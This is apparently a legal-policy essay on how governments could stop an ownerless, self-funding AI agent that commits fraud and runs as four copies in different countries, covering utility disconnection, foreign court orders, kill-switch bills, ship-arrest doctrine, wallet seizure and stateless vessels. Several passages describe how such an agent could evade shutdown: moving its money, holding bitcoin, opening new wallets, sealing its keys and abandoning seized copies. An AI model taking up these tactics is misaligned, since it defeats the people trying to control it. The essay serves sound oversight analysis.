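Texas has gone further with a law, which its governor signed in June 2025, that lets utilities forcibly disconnect large users such as data centres in a grid emergency, pv magazine reports. State regulators then began to work out when and how the cuts would happen, according to The Spokesman-Review. The law's purpose is to prevent blackouts, so using it against an AI agent when electricity is plentiful would be hard to defend. Still, it shows that a legislature can give utilities the power to disconnect a data centre, and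 that utilities can prepare to use it.

Disconnection also may not stop the machines running copy A. Data centres have batteries and generators so that they can keep running when the grid fails, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power did this. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes an episode this year in which data centres drawing 3 gigawatts dropped off PJM's grid within seconds. Grid engineers worry about such sudden drops because they can destabilise everyone else's supply.

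A few sites barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that rely mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When the gas turbines failed at a smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia in July, it ran on diesel generators. To shut down such a site, officials would have to cut off its fuel supply or send someone inside, and that person could just switch off the agent's server.

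The white paper covers only US domestic authority, not international coordination. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, though Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents apparently can. Its pessimistic finding therefore concerns an easier case for the authorities than an ownerless agent with four copies.

### Reaching abroad through a company's home state

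Suppose the firm hosting copy B belongs to an American parent company. An American judge has power over the parent, though not over the building where copy B runs, and could fine the parent until it switched the machine off. Several disputes have tested the limits of this power.

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for emails in a Microsoft customer's account. Microsoft found that the messages were on a server in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages from the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the matter in March by passing the CLOUD Act, and the court dismissed the case as moot.

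The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can request data directly from American companies, and it allows some challenges when disclosure would break foreign law. *Microsoft Ireland* and the CLOUD Act both concern the disclosure of data, and neither gives an American judge the power to shut down a program in Dublin. Investigators could use the Act to get copy B's account records and perhaps trace its wallet, but this would not stop copy B from running.

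A Canadian case is closer to a shutdown. Equustek, a small technology company, accused a distributor called Datalink of selling copies of its products. Datalink left Canada, ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown place. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove Datalink's websites from its search results around the world, although Google had done nothing wrong. The court used its power over Google to act against a seller it couldn't reach. A few months later, a federal court in California declared that the order could not be enforced in the United States.

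By the same reasoning, an American judge might order the parent to switch off copy B. The order would not break the *Lotus* rule in the most obvious way, because no American official would enter the foreign building. The host state could still object that the judge was exercising power on its territory through a private company, and it could forbid the subsidiary to comply. Copy B's host state would probably welcome the help, but copy C's would not. If copy C's hosting firm has no foreign parent, staff or assets, a foreign judge also has no one to penalize for ignoring the order.

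### Two models offline for 18 days

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models offline worldwide by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

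Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Access returned on 30 June, after the company trained a filter to block the known way around the safeguards.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Perez writes that the directive was unpublished and its legal basis unstated, but Rasser writes that the government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. It is unsettled whether those rules cover a foreigner who only uses a model. Rasser cites an analysis on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, which notes that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server. A customer, Legion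 LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had no statutory authority for the directive.

The order worked anyway because Lutnick could send it to a named executive whose company had offices, staff and money in the United States and controlled the servers through which everyone reached the models. The company complied within hours and argued against the order only afterwards. If Lutnick had sent the order to an ownerless agent, nobody would have been answerable for ignoring it.

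An order of this kind could still hurt an ownerless agent indirectly. If all four copies had been renting access to Fable 5, all of them, including copies C and D, would have lost it on 12 June. They could have recovered by switching to another company's model, so to keep them off, the government would have needed to reach every company that might sell to them. A copy that carried its own weights would not have been affected.

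### Powers in Europe, Britain and Asia

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Just three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation, and none covers the servers, chips or electricity that the system runs on. The survey includes only AI-specific instruments, however, and warrants, injunctions and general emergency powers can also apply to hosting companies.

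The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those duties would probably not apply to Copy A anyway, since bookkeeping and translation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. National authorities can order the maker or user of a dangerous system to correct, withdraw or recall it, but a cloud company that only rents out servers is neither. The European Commission has the strongest power. It can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. That could cut off copies that rent access to a model, much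 as Lutnick's letter did.

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026 and has not passed one since. Its Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, including rules to confiscate property. Ministers could presumably use it to order a data centre to shut down. But the Act requires a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and an agent that defrauds savers would hardly qualify. British governments did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, was better suited to copy A because it proposed letting judges order providers to suspend internet addresses used for serious crime.

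China uses its AI rules mainly to control information. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. Under rules in force since July 2026, companies that offer humanlike chatbots must limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat. These powers again depend on there being a provider. But the Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese government could therefore isolate a copy without finding its owner, but this would also disconnect other users in the area.

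South Korea comes closest to having an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency can require a system's developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no institution is responsible for using it. In Vietnam, a law in force since March 2026 allows the authorities to require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Neither law specifically names hosting companies as recipients of these orders.

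The United States has only proposals for such rules. California's SB 1047 would have required model developers, and some operators of large computing clusters, to maintain a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order developers to slow or shut down their systems. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the triggers include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars in damage. Defying an order could cost up to 20 million dollars a day.

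The bill would do little about copy A. It applies to companies with at least 500 million dollars in annual revenue from a model that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The small company that built the agent would not have qualified, and the bill does not address orders to hosts. In an article posted by his office, Ted Lieu also says that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If copy A carries the weights of such a model, its cloud company is still the only one that can easily switch it off, and the bill would not require the company to do so.

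## Can a court act against software that has no owner?

A court usually issues an order to a hosting company as part of a case, and a case usually needs a defendant. The company that built the agent with four copies no longer exists, and nobody can sue the agent because it is not a legal person. Courts have an old way around this problem, the *action in rem* (Latin for "against a thing"). The case is against a ship, a cargo or a sum of money, and the judgment decides what happens to that thing, whoever owns it.

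### How a court arrests a ship

Suppose a freighter owned by a foreign shell company rams a pier in Houston, and the courts in the company's country won't help. American law gives the pier's owner a maritime lien, a claim on the ship itself that normally survives the ship's sale.

The freighter must be within the court's reach, because a judge in Houston cannot arrest a ship in Lagos. While it is in port, the pier's owner asks the court for a warrant, and a US marshal serves it on board, after which the ship may not leave. Under the court rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, if nobody gets the ship released within 14 days, the pier's owner must announce the arrest in a newspaper so that anyone with an interest in the ship can come forward.

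The shipowner can get the ship back by posting security, and the case then continues against that money. If nobody posts it, the marshal can sell the ship, as IRMI's *In Rem Admiralty Jurisdiction and the Supplemental Rules* explains, and the court pays the creditors from the proceeds. Owners have a strong reason to pay because a ship under arrest earns nothing and still needs a crew and a berth.

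### Forfeiture and 422 casks of wine

In *civil forfeiture*, governments use the same kind of case to take property linked to a crime without convicting anyone. American federal courts follow Supplemental Rule G in these cases. The government files a complaint against the property, with enough detail to support a reasonable belief that it can prove its case. Under the 2006 text in the U.S. Reports, a court clerk issues the warrant to arrest the property if the government already holds it. Otherwise a judge must first find probable cause, unless a court order already restrains the property. The government must also publish notice before it can win a judgment, according to Justia's *Rule G*.

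In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the US Supreme Court explained who may answer such a notice. Federal officials in Louisiana had seized the wine, alleging that it was Malaga exported from New York as sherry to collect a refund of duty. The firm Hazard & Williams claimed the casks, and a jury found in its favour. The government then objected that the real owner was Charles Hall.

Justice Joseph Story replied that the objection came too late. Only someone with a proprietary interest in a thing may defend it, and the government should have challenged the firm's interest at the start. Story added that if a court finds that the property belongs to an absent third person, it may keep the property until that person claims it. The government lost, and the wine went back to Hazard & Williams.

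A court can take custody of property that an AI agent controls without knowing who owns the property. The agent could not contest the case, because it cannot own anything. If no one else came forward, the government could win by default, but it would still have to identify a law that makes the property forfeitable.

### Servers, weights and accounts

For fraud, American forfeiture law mainly covers the proceeds. It covers the tools only sometimes, such as when the agent used them to launder money or break into computers. The cloud company owns Copy A's server and could keep it by proving that it did not know about the fraud.

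A court might instead order the company to delete the agent's files, including any model weights. That would end copy A without harming other customers. But the agent could replace everything it lost, because the other copies may hold the same weights, and if the model is open-weight, a new copy can download them.

An agent's accounts are easier to seize because somebody administers them. Ship-arrest rules have long covered intangible property. An older text in the U.S. Reports let a judge order anyone holding such property to explain why they should not hand it over. A payment company that held the agent's balance could receive a similar order, and would risk its own money by refusing.

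If property is abroad, Rule G lets American officials send a warrant to the authorities in that country. This helps little with the other three copies, because only copy B's host state is known to be willing to cooperate, and that state has no procedure for shutting down a copy.

### The shared wallet

The wallet matters more than any one server because all four copies of the software pay their bills from it. A court may first have to decide where the wallet is. English judges have placed cryptocurrency where its owner lives, but that approach doesn't work if the cryptocurrency has no owner. American law lets a federal court hear some forfeiture cases about property abroad, but the court still needs someone who can carry out its order.

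Only someone with the secret key can move bitcoin or ether. In June 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers. A magistrate judge in California issued the seizure warrant, but the FBI could carry it out only because it had obtained the key.

The four-copy agent may be vulnerable in the same way, because copy A's machine probably holds the key or some means of using it. If investigators record the machine's memory before shutting it down, they might be able to empty the wallet that funds all four copies, including the two they cannot reach. The agent could prevent this by keeping the key in a sealed chip or requiring several copies to approve each payment. Any copy that notices trouble could also move the money within minutes, possibly before investigators can take it.

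Stablecoins give a court a better target. These are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can blacklist a wallet's address without having its key or knowing its location, and the token's software then rejects any transfer from that address. In June 2025, US prosecutors filed a forfeiture case against about 225 million dollars in Tether's tokens, which they linked to investment scams, after Tether had helped to freeze them. The GENIUS Act, a federal law passed a month later, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. The act takes effect no later than January 2027.

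A freeze on the agent's stablecoins would affect every copy at once, wherever it runs, which no court order about a server can do. The agent could protect itself by holding bitcoin, which has no issuer, and swapping it for stablecoins only when a bill is due. It could also open a new wallet for free and send its new income there. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour per copy, so four copies need about 672 dollars a week. A freeze would shut down an agent that relies on its savings, but one that still earns that much each week could survive unless investigators trace and freeze each new wallet before the next bill.

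### Tornado Cash and code that no one could own

A company can freeze a stablecoin because it has kept control over the token's code. In 2022 the US government tried to block code that nobody controlled.

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers put it on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019 as a set of *smart contracts*, programs that run automatically when someone sends them money or a command. A user might send 100 ether to a pool that holds other people's deposits and receive a secret code. The user can later use that code to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match withdrawals with deposits.

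At first the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, and at least 20 of the contracts became unchangeable. The developers then created an organisation whose token holders could vote on new projects and optional features but could not change the pools.

Criminals used the mixer too. In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, alleging that it had been used to help launder more than 7 billion dollars. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, that included over 455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. Circle quickly froze its tokens at the listed addresses, while Tether waited for a specific request from law enforcement. Six users sued the Treasury, including one who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without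 attracting Russian hackers.

The users lost in a Texas district court but won on appeal in November 2024. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for the federal appeals court in New Orleans that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The main statute, from 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It does not define "property", so Willett used the ordinary meaning, something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, including the power to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even under sanctions the North Koreans could withdraw their money.

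The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and with an unchangeable program there is no second party. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins. But a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, and Tornado Cash's developers could do none of this to the pools. The pools were not a service either, because a service involves human effort and the pools were only tools. Willett acknowledged that this left some dangerous technology outside the sanctions law, and said Congress would have to fix it. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" under the statute or had an "interest" in the code.

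The Treasury first told the district court it would accept a judgment limited to the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. OFAC (2025) then took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March but kept its sanctions on one individual. Government lawyers argued that this ended the case, but the users wanted a guarantee against new sanctions. In late April the district judge barred the government from sanctioning the software again, as DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* reported.

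Legal action against the developers of Tornado Cash has been more successful than action against the code itself. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the two more serious charges.

Willett's reasoning would not protect copy A, because the cloud company can shut it down. It probably wouldn't protect the wallet either, since whoever has the key can spend the money and keep everyone else out. It could protect an unchangeable contract the agent had placed on a blockchain, such as one that automatically pays for new copies. Sanctions might also fail against an ownerless agent because the 1977 statute requires a foreign interest in the property. If the agent belongs to no one, the government might be unable to show that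 any foreigner has an interest in its wallet.

### Ooki DAO and service by chat box

A year and a half before the Tornado Cash ruling, a court in California entered judgment against a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) that looked almost as hard to reach as Tornado Cash. A DAO is a group that runs a project through software on a blockchain, usually by letting its token holders vote.

Ooki DAO's software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company bZeroX ran the software until August 2021, when it transferred control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, sued the DAO in September 2022, alleging that the founders had made the transfer to escape regulation.

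The CFTC could find no address for Ooki DAO and no identifiable person to accept the court papers, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. Judge William Orrick's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service* let the agency deliver them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and post a notice in its online forum. The DeFi Education Fund objected in a brief that this might not reach the token holders who voted, and that the DAO was not an association that anyone could sue. Orrick rejected both objections in December 2022.

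Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge Orrick found it liable as an unincorporated association, fined it $643,542 and banned it from further violations. He also ordered the removal of its website, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The CFTC called the result a wake-up call for anyone who hoped to avoid the law by adopting a DAO structure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023). The order is a weaker precedent than that suggests, because in a default judgment the judge assumes the claimant's facts are true.

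The two cases differ in how much control the token holders had. Ooki's token holders had keys that let them update the code, pause trading and redirect deposits, while Tornado Cash's token holders had no such power over the pools. The law firm BCLP concludes, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, that Willett's reasoning would not seem to help a DAO that keeps some control of its software. The judges also decided different questions. Orrick had to decide whether a group of people was a "person" that the CFTC could sue, and Willett whether code was "property" that the government could block.

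An ownerless agent does not fit either case well. It has no voters who could obey a judgment, so a message in its chat box would reach only a program. Companies have sued unnamed operators of botnets, but those suits assume that human operators exist. Unlike the pools, though, the agent consists mostly of ordinary files on machines that somebody can switch off.

### Finding the agent a new owner

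The law could give an ownerless agent an owner, as English law already does for some property. When an English company dissolves, whatever it still owns passes to the Crown. If such a company had built the four-copy agent and then dissolved, the Crown might now own the agent's software and any money in its wallet on the day of dissolution, but it would have no password to access them.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes extending two old doctrines of property law to untraceable AI agents. *Accession* gives a thing to the owner of whatever it is attached to, as a tree belongs to the owner of the land. Fagan would apply it when an agent runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively. *First possession* gives an unowned thing to whoever takes it first. Fagan would apply it in a large commercial cloud, where the first party to decrypt the agent and take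 custody of it would own it. If an agent were not worth capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

Fagan worries mainly about tax. An automated tax-filing service with no traceable owner might pay nothing on its income and undercut rivals that do pay. People would then have a reason to give up ownership of their agents. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that no one owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions. Under Fagan's rules, someone would soon own such an agent and owe tax on its income.

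If anyone who captured an ownerless agent became its owner, a state that wanted to stop the agent would have someone to serve with a court order. But this plan works best for agents that do little harm. Many people would try to capture a profitable translation business, but few would want to own a program that commits fraud, because its victims might sue them. Bounties could fix that, though paying for each captured copy would also reward anyone who secretly released more. Capturing an agent would also usually require breaking into someone else's cloud account, which is a crime in most countries, so a legislature would have to permit it.

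Copying causes a deeper problem. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 case about first possession, a New York court awarded a fox to the man who killed it, although another man had been chasing it. By the same logic, tracing copy D would not be enough to own it. Capturing copy A would not give the hunter control of the other copies or an obvious claim to them, just as catching one fox gives nobody a right to the rest. The hunter might also take the money in the wallet, which is the most valuable part, and leave the program running.

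Accession could make a householder the owner of an agent that had secretly installed itself on their TV box. This would give the authorities someone to contact, but it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for the agent's past frauds.

### Treating the agent like a ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes making the agent itself answerable. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A legislature could, for instance, make an agent subject to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

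The main example in one proposal is an agent that pays for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. The proposal compares the agent to a ship, which is mobile and dangerous and often has an owner whom nobody can reach. Maritime law therefore treats the ship as a defendant. A court could similarly give judgment against an agent, seize its working capital and "arrest" its core software. The agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through a public register or a cryptographic address.

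Lawyers disagree about whether ship arrest is a precedent for acting against ownerless software. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that an action in rem lets a court bind everyone with an interest in a thing, including people who are absent or unknown, without making the thing a person or holding it responsible. They cite a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", in which no one supposed that the powders had legal standing. American courts have often spoken of a guilty ship, but Britain's highest court rejected that idea in 1997 and held that the shipowners are the real defendants.

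Alexander and colleagues interpret most modern cases better, but their reading doesn't rule out the practical proposal. If a court can condemn a powder without calling it a person, a legislature could let courts condemn an agent's software and money the same way. It could also give victims a lien on the agent's assets, like the pier owner's lien on the freighter. Personhood would matter more if the agent signed contracts or defended itself in court.

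The stronger objection is that arresting a ship immobilises it, while seizing one copy of an agent leaves the others running. A freighter may be worth tens of millions of dollars, so its owner will pay a great deal to free it. A replacement copy of an agent may cost a dollar an hour to run. If a court seized one copy and demanded security for its release, the agent would do better to abandon it and start another elsewhere.

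Seizing capital is the more promising half of the proposal because the copies share one wallet, which makes the wallet more like a ship's hull than any server is. But unlike a shipowner, who cannot build a second hull in a few minutes, the agent can open a second wallet and divide its money before anyone files a claim.

Under maritime law in England and many other countries, a claimant who cannot catch the ship that caused the damage may be able to arrest a *sister ship* with the same owner. Extending this rule to software would let the victims of copy B's fraud proceed against copy A, which is in a state with working courts. But sister ships are linked by their owner, and the four copies have none, so a court would need some other test for whether they are one agent. Even then, it could arrest only the copies within its reach.

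## What may states do to ships without a nationality, and would that reach software?

A court can arrest a ship only within its reach, so a tanker can avoid arrest for years by staying out of unfriendly ports. But if the tanker has no nationality, a foreign warship may stop and board it on the high seas without asking any government first. An AI agent that nobody owns seems similar. When copy C's host state refuses every request to shut the copy down, other states might want to treat it the way navies treat ships without a nationality.

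### Articles 92 and 110

A ship takes its nationality from the state that registers it. Article 92 of UNCLOS requires it to sail under one flag. On the high seas, only the flag state has jurisdiction over the ship, apart from a few exceptions in treaties. A French frigate that meets a Panamanian freighter in the middle of the Atlantic must normally leave it alone, even if the freighter is breaking French law.

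Article 92 is also meant to stop ships from switching flags to escape the law. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage unless it really changes owner or register. A ship that sails under two or more flags, using whichever is convenient, cannot claim any of those nationalities, and other states may treat it as stateless.

States dislike stateless ships because nobody is responsible for them. McLaughlin explains in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding* that the crew's home countries could still apply their laws to their own citizens, but no state would have authority over the ship itself. People could commit crimes on such a ship with impunity.

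Under the right of visit in Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading, certain unauthorised broadcasting, or a lack of nationality. It may also board a ship suspected of hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. The right applies on the high seas and in the exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from a coast, but not in the territorial sea, the first 12 miles.

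Stopping a ship for good can take four separate powers, and Article 110 grants only two of them:

- **Boarding.** The warship may send a boat, under an officer, to the suspected ship.
- **Verification.** The officer must first check the ship's right to fly its flag, and may search further only if the documents leave the suspicion standing.
- **Seizure.** Article 110 does not say that the warship may keep the ship or its cargo.
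- **Prosecution.** Nor does it say that the warship's home state may put anyone on trial.

If the suspicion turns out to be wrong and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state must pay for any loss. Agarwal (2026), in *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*, points out that UNCLOS has separate articles allowing arrest and seizure for piracy and unauthorised broadcasting, but none for statelessness. The drafters may have left it out because they thought a missing flag was less serious.

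On 1 December 2026 a European Union naval mission used only the first two powers on the oil tanker Soufia 1, about 70 nautical miles off Oman. It suspected that the tanker had no nationality. According to ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026), Spanish commandos boarded from a helicopter while two more teams arrived by boat, and the crew of 24 did not resist. The commandos photographed the ship's papers, and after further checks the mission confirmed that the tanker had no valid flag, then let it sail on. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) notes that the right to verify a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize the ship for breaking sanctions.

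### May any state prosecute?

Lawyers disagree about whether a state that finds a stateless ship may seize it and try its crew. Under what the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the "Any State Theory", every state has full jurisdiction over a stateless ship. Under what the firm calls the "Nexus State Theory", a state also needs some connection to the ship, such as the nationality of its crew or of the people who profit from it.

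The classic authority for the first view is *Molvan v. Attorney-General for Palestine* (1948). In 1946 a British destroyer stopped the Asya, which was carrying hundreds of Jewish immigrants to British-ruled Palestine. The ship at first flew no flag, then a Turkish one, then a Zionist one, which was not yet any state's flag. A court in Palestine confiscated the ship, and its owner, Naim Molvan, objected that the navy had stopped it on the high seas. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for territories under British rule, ruled against him. It held that the freedom of the seas belongs to ships entitled to fly a state's flag, so stopping the Asya had not wronged any state.

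This argument assumes that international law protects ships through the rights of their flag states. If a navy wrongly boards a Panamanian ship, Panama can complain, but nobody can complain on behalf of a ship with no flag. The argument also fits the *Lotus* judgment, which let states apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule forbade it.

An American federal appeals court took the same view in *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982). The defendants, who had crewed stateless boats carrying marijuana, argued that prosecutors had shown no link between the boats and the United States. The court called stateless vessels "international pariahs" and held that statelessness alone gave the United States jurisdiction. It reasoned that smugglers could otherwise use any unregistered boat to escape every country's law.

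Congress wrote this approach into the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act of 1986, which lets American courts try foreign drug smugglers on stateless boats wherever the drugs are going. When a boarding officer asks the master for the boat's nationality, the boat counts as stateless if the master makes no claim, if the country named denies the claim, or if that country does not "affirmatively and unequivocally" confirm it. In 2022 Congress added boats on which nobody admits to being in charge and that show no other sign of nationality. A judge decides whether the boat qualifies as stateless, and defendants cannot use a violation of international law during the boarding as a defense.

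The rule about unconfirmed claims led to a long court case. In October 2015 the US Coast Guard stopped a speedboat in the western Caribbean and found traces of cocaine. The master said the boat was Costa Rican, but Costa Rica replied that it could neither confirm nor deny this, so American prosecutors treated the boat as stateless. Two of the men on board, José Dávila-Reyes and José Reyes-Valdivia, pleaded guilty but kept their right to appeal.

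In January 2022 three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, threw out their convictions. They held that under international law a boat does not lose its nationality just because the country named fails to confirm it, and that Congress therefore had no power to punish foreigners on such a boat. The full court withdrew that decision, heard the case again and upheld the convictions in October 2023, without settling how far international law limits Congress. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2024, so the convictions stand. In 2025 the appeals court that had decided *Marino-Garcia* went further, holding in *United States v. Canario-Vilomar* that international law did not restrict how Congress could define a stateless vessel.

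Many scholars of the law of the sea reject the American approach. *Interceptions in the high seas* (Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, 2026) lists several who require a link between the ship and the state that seizes it. In their view, the boarding state does not gain authority over a ship just because no other state may object. The people on board still have nationalities, and their governments may object to a foreign trial. One of these scholars, Papastavridis, accepts that a navy may escort a stateless ship to port, but only to identify the ship and the people on board.

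The text of UNCLOS supports the scholars better, because it spells out powers of seizure for other offences. But Britain, the United States and increasingly the EU hold that any state has full jurisdiction over stateless ships, and few governments besides Russia have protested. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues still find no consistent state practice, so neither theory is settled law.

### The tanker boardings of 2025 and 2026

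Most of the recent boardings involve the *shadow fleet*, hundreds of ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil, mainly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. As Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues stress, a state's own sanctions give it no right to board a foreign ship on the high seas. Governments therefore look for a problem with the ship's flag, and some registries have helped them by removing sanctioned ships.

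The number of boardings has grown quickly. European states seized nine suspected shadow fleet tankers between January and 25 June 2026, according to MarineLink's *French Navy Seizes Tanker Linked to Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026). EU naval missions, which mostly inspect ships and let them go, had boarded six by the end of August, according to Schuler's *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). Agarwal's list includes the Ethera, which Belgium boarded in the North Sea with French air support.

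| Ship | Date | Boarding state | Finding | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | December 2025 | United States | False Guyanese flag | US sanctions and forfeiture law | US sold the cargo; court dismissed the forfeiture case |
| Marinera (earlier Bella 1) | 7 January 2026 | United States, with British support | Stateless according to the US, Russian according to Russia | Alleged statelessness; US forfeiture law | US sold it for scrap; captain went to jail |
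| Al Jafzia, Asphalt Star, Stellar Ruby | Early February 2026 | India | False flags on the first two; nobody disputed the third's Iranian flag | Indian criminal, customs, petroleum and shipping laws | India detained all three; Al Jafzia later ran aground |
| Ethera | Early March 2026 | Belgium | False Guinean flag | Lack of a valid flag | Belgium seized it |
| Sea Owl 1 | 12 March 2026 | Sweden | False Comorian flag | Swedish ban on operating, over flag and documents | Sweden released it in October under a new flag |
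| Tagor | 31 May 2026 | France | Suspected false Cameroonian flag | Article 110, then French law | Fine and release after a month |
| Smyrtos | 14 June 2026 | United Kingdom | Cameroon had struck it off | Article 110, then British sanctions law | Still at anchor in December; captain awaiting trial |
| DF Peak | October 2026 | France | False Beninese flag | French Transport Code | $1 million fine and release after six weeks |
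| Midag | 13 November 2026 | EU mission | False flag | Article 110 | Sailed on |
| Soufia 1 | 1 December 2026 | EU mission | No valid flag | Article 110 | Sailed on |

The Marinera is the most disputed case. On 20 December 2025 the US Coast Guard tried to board the ship in the Caribbean. It was then called Bella 1 and was probably flying a false Guyanese flag. The crew resisted and fled into the Atlantic. During the chase they painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered the ship as the Marinera and sent a diplomatic note asking Washington to stop the pursuit. American forces boarded it anyway on 7 January, about 190 miles south of Iceland.

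The US and British governments said the tanker was still stateless. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the US government maintained that the Russian registration did not comply with Article 92. McLaughlin doubts this, as do Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues, because Article 92 allows a real change of register during a voyage. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under UNCLOS, has also held that other states may not reject a flag because the ship's ties to the flag state look weak. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues argue that even if the tanker had no nationality when the chase began, it had one by the time it was boarded.

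RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent*, a commentary from a London defence institute, calls a change of flag during a pursuit legally untested. It also notes that the United States itself put its flag on a ship at sea in July 1987, when the Kuwaiti tanker al-Rekkah raised the American flag in the Gulf of Oman to gain protection during the Iran-Iraq War. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case. The American argument would be stronger if a fleeing ship could not change its status until the chase ended, but Article 92 contains no such rule.

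The United States then treated the ship as its own to sell. In *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026), The Maritime Executive, a shipping news site, reported that a court approved a sale for $9.1 million in April. The tanker reached a scrapyard in Bangladesh in November. A Russian company is contesting the sale and says it bought the ship three days before the first attempted boarding. In August, a US court sentenced the captain to jail, to be followed by deportation, for disobeying the Coast Guard.

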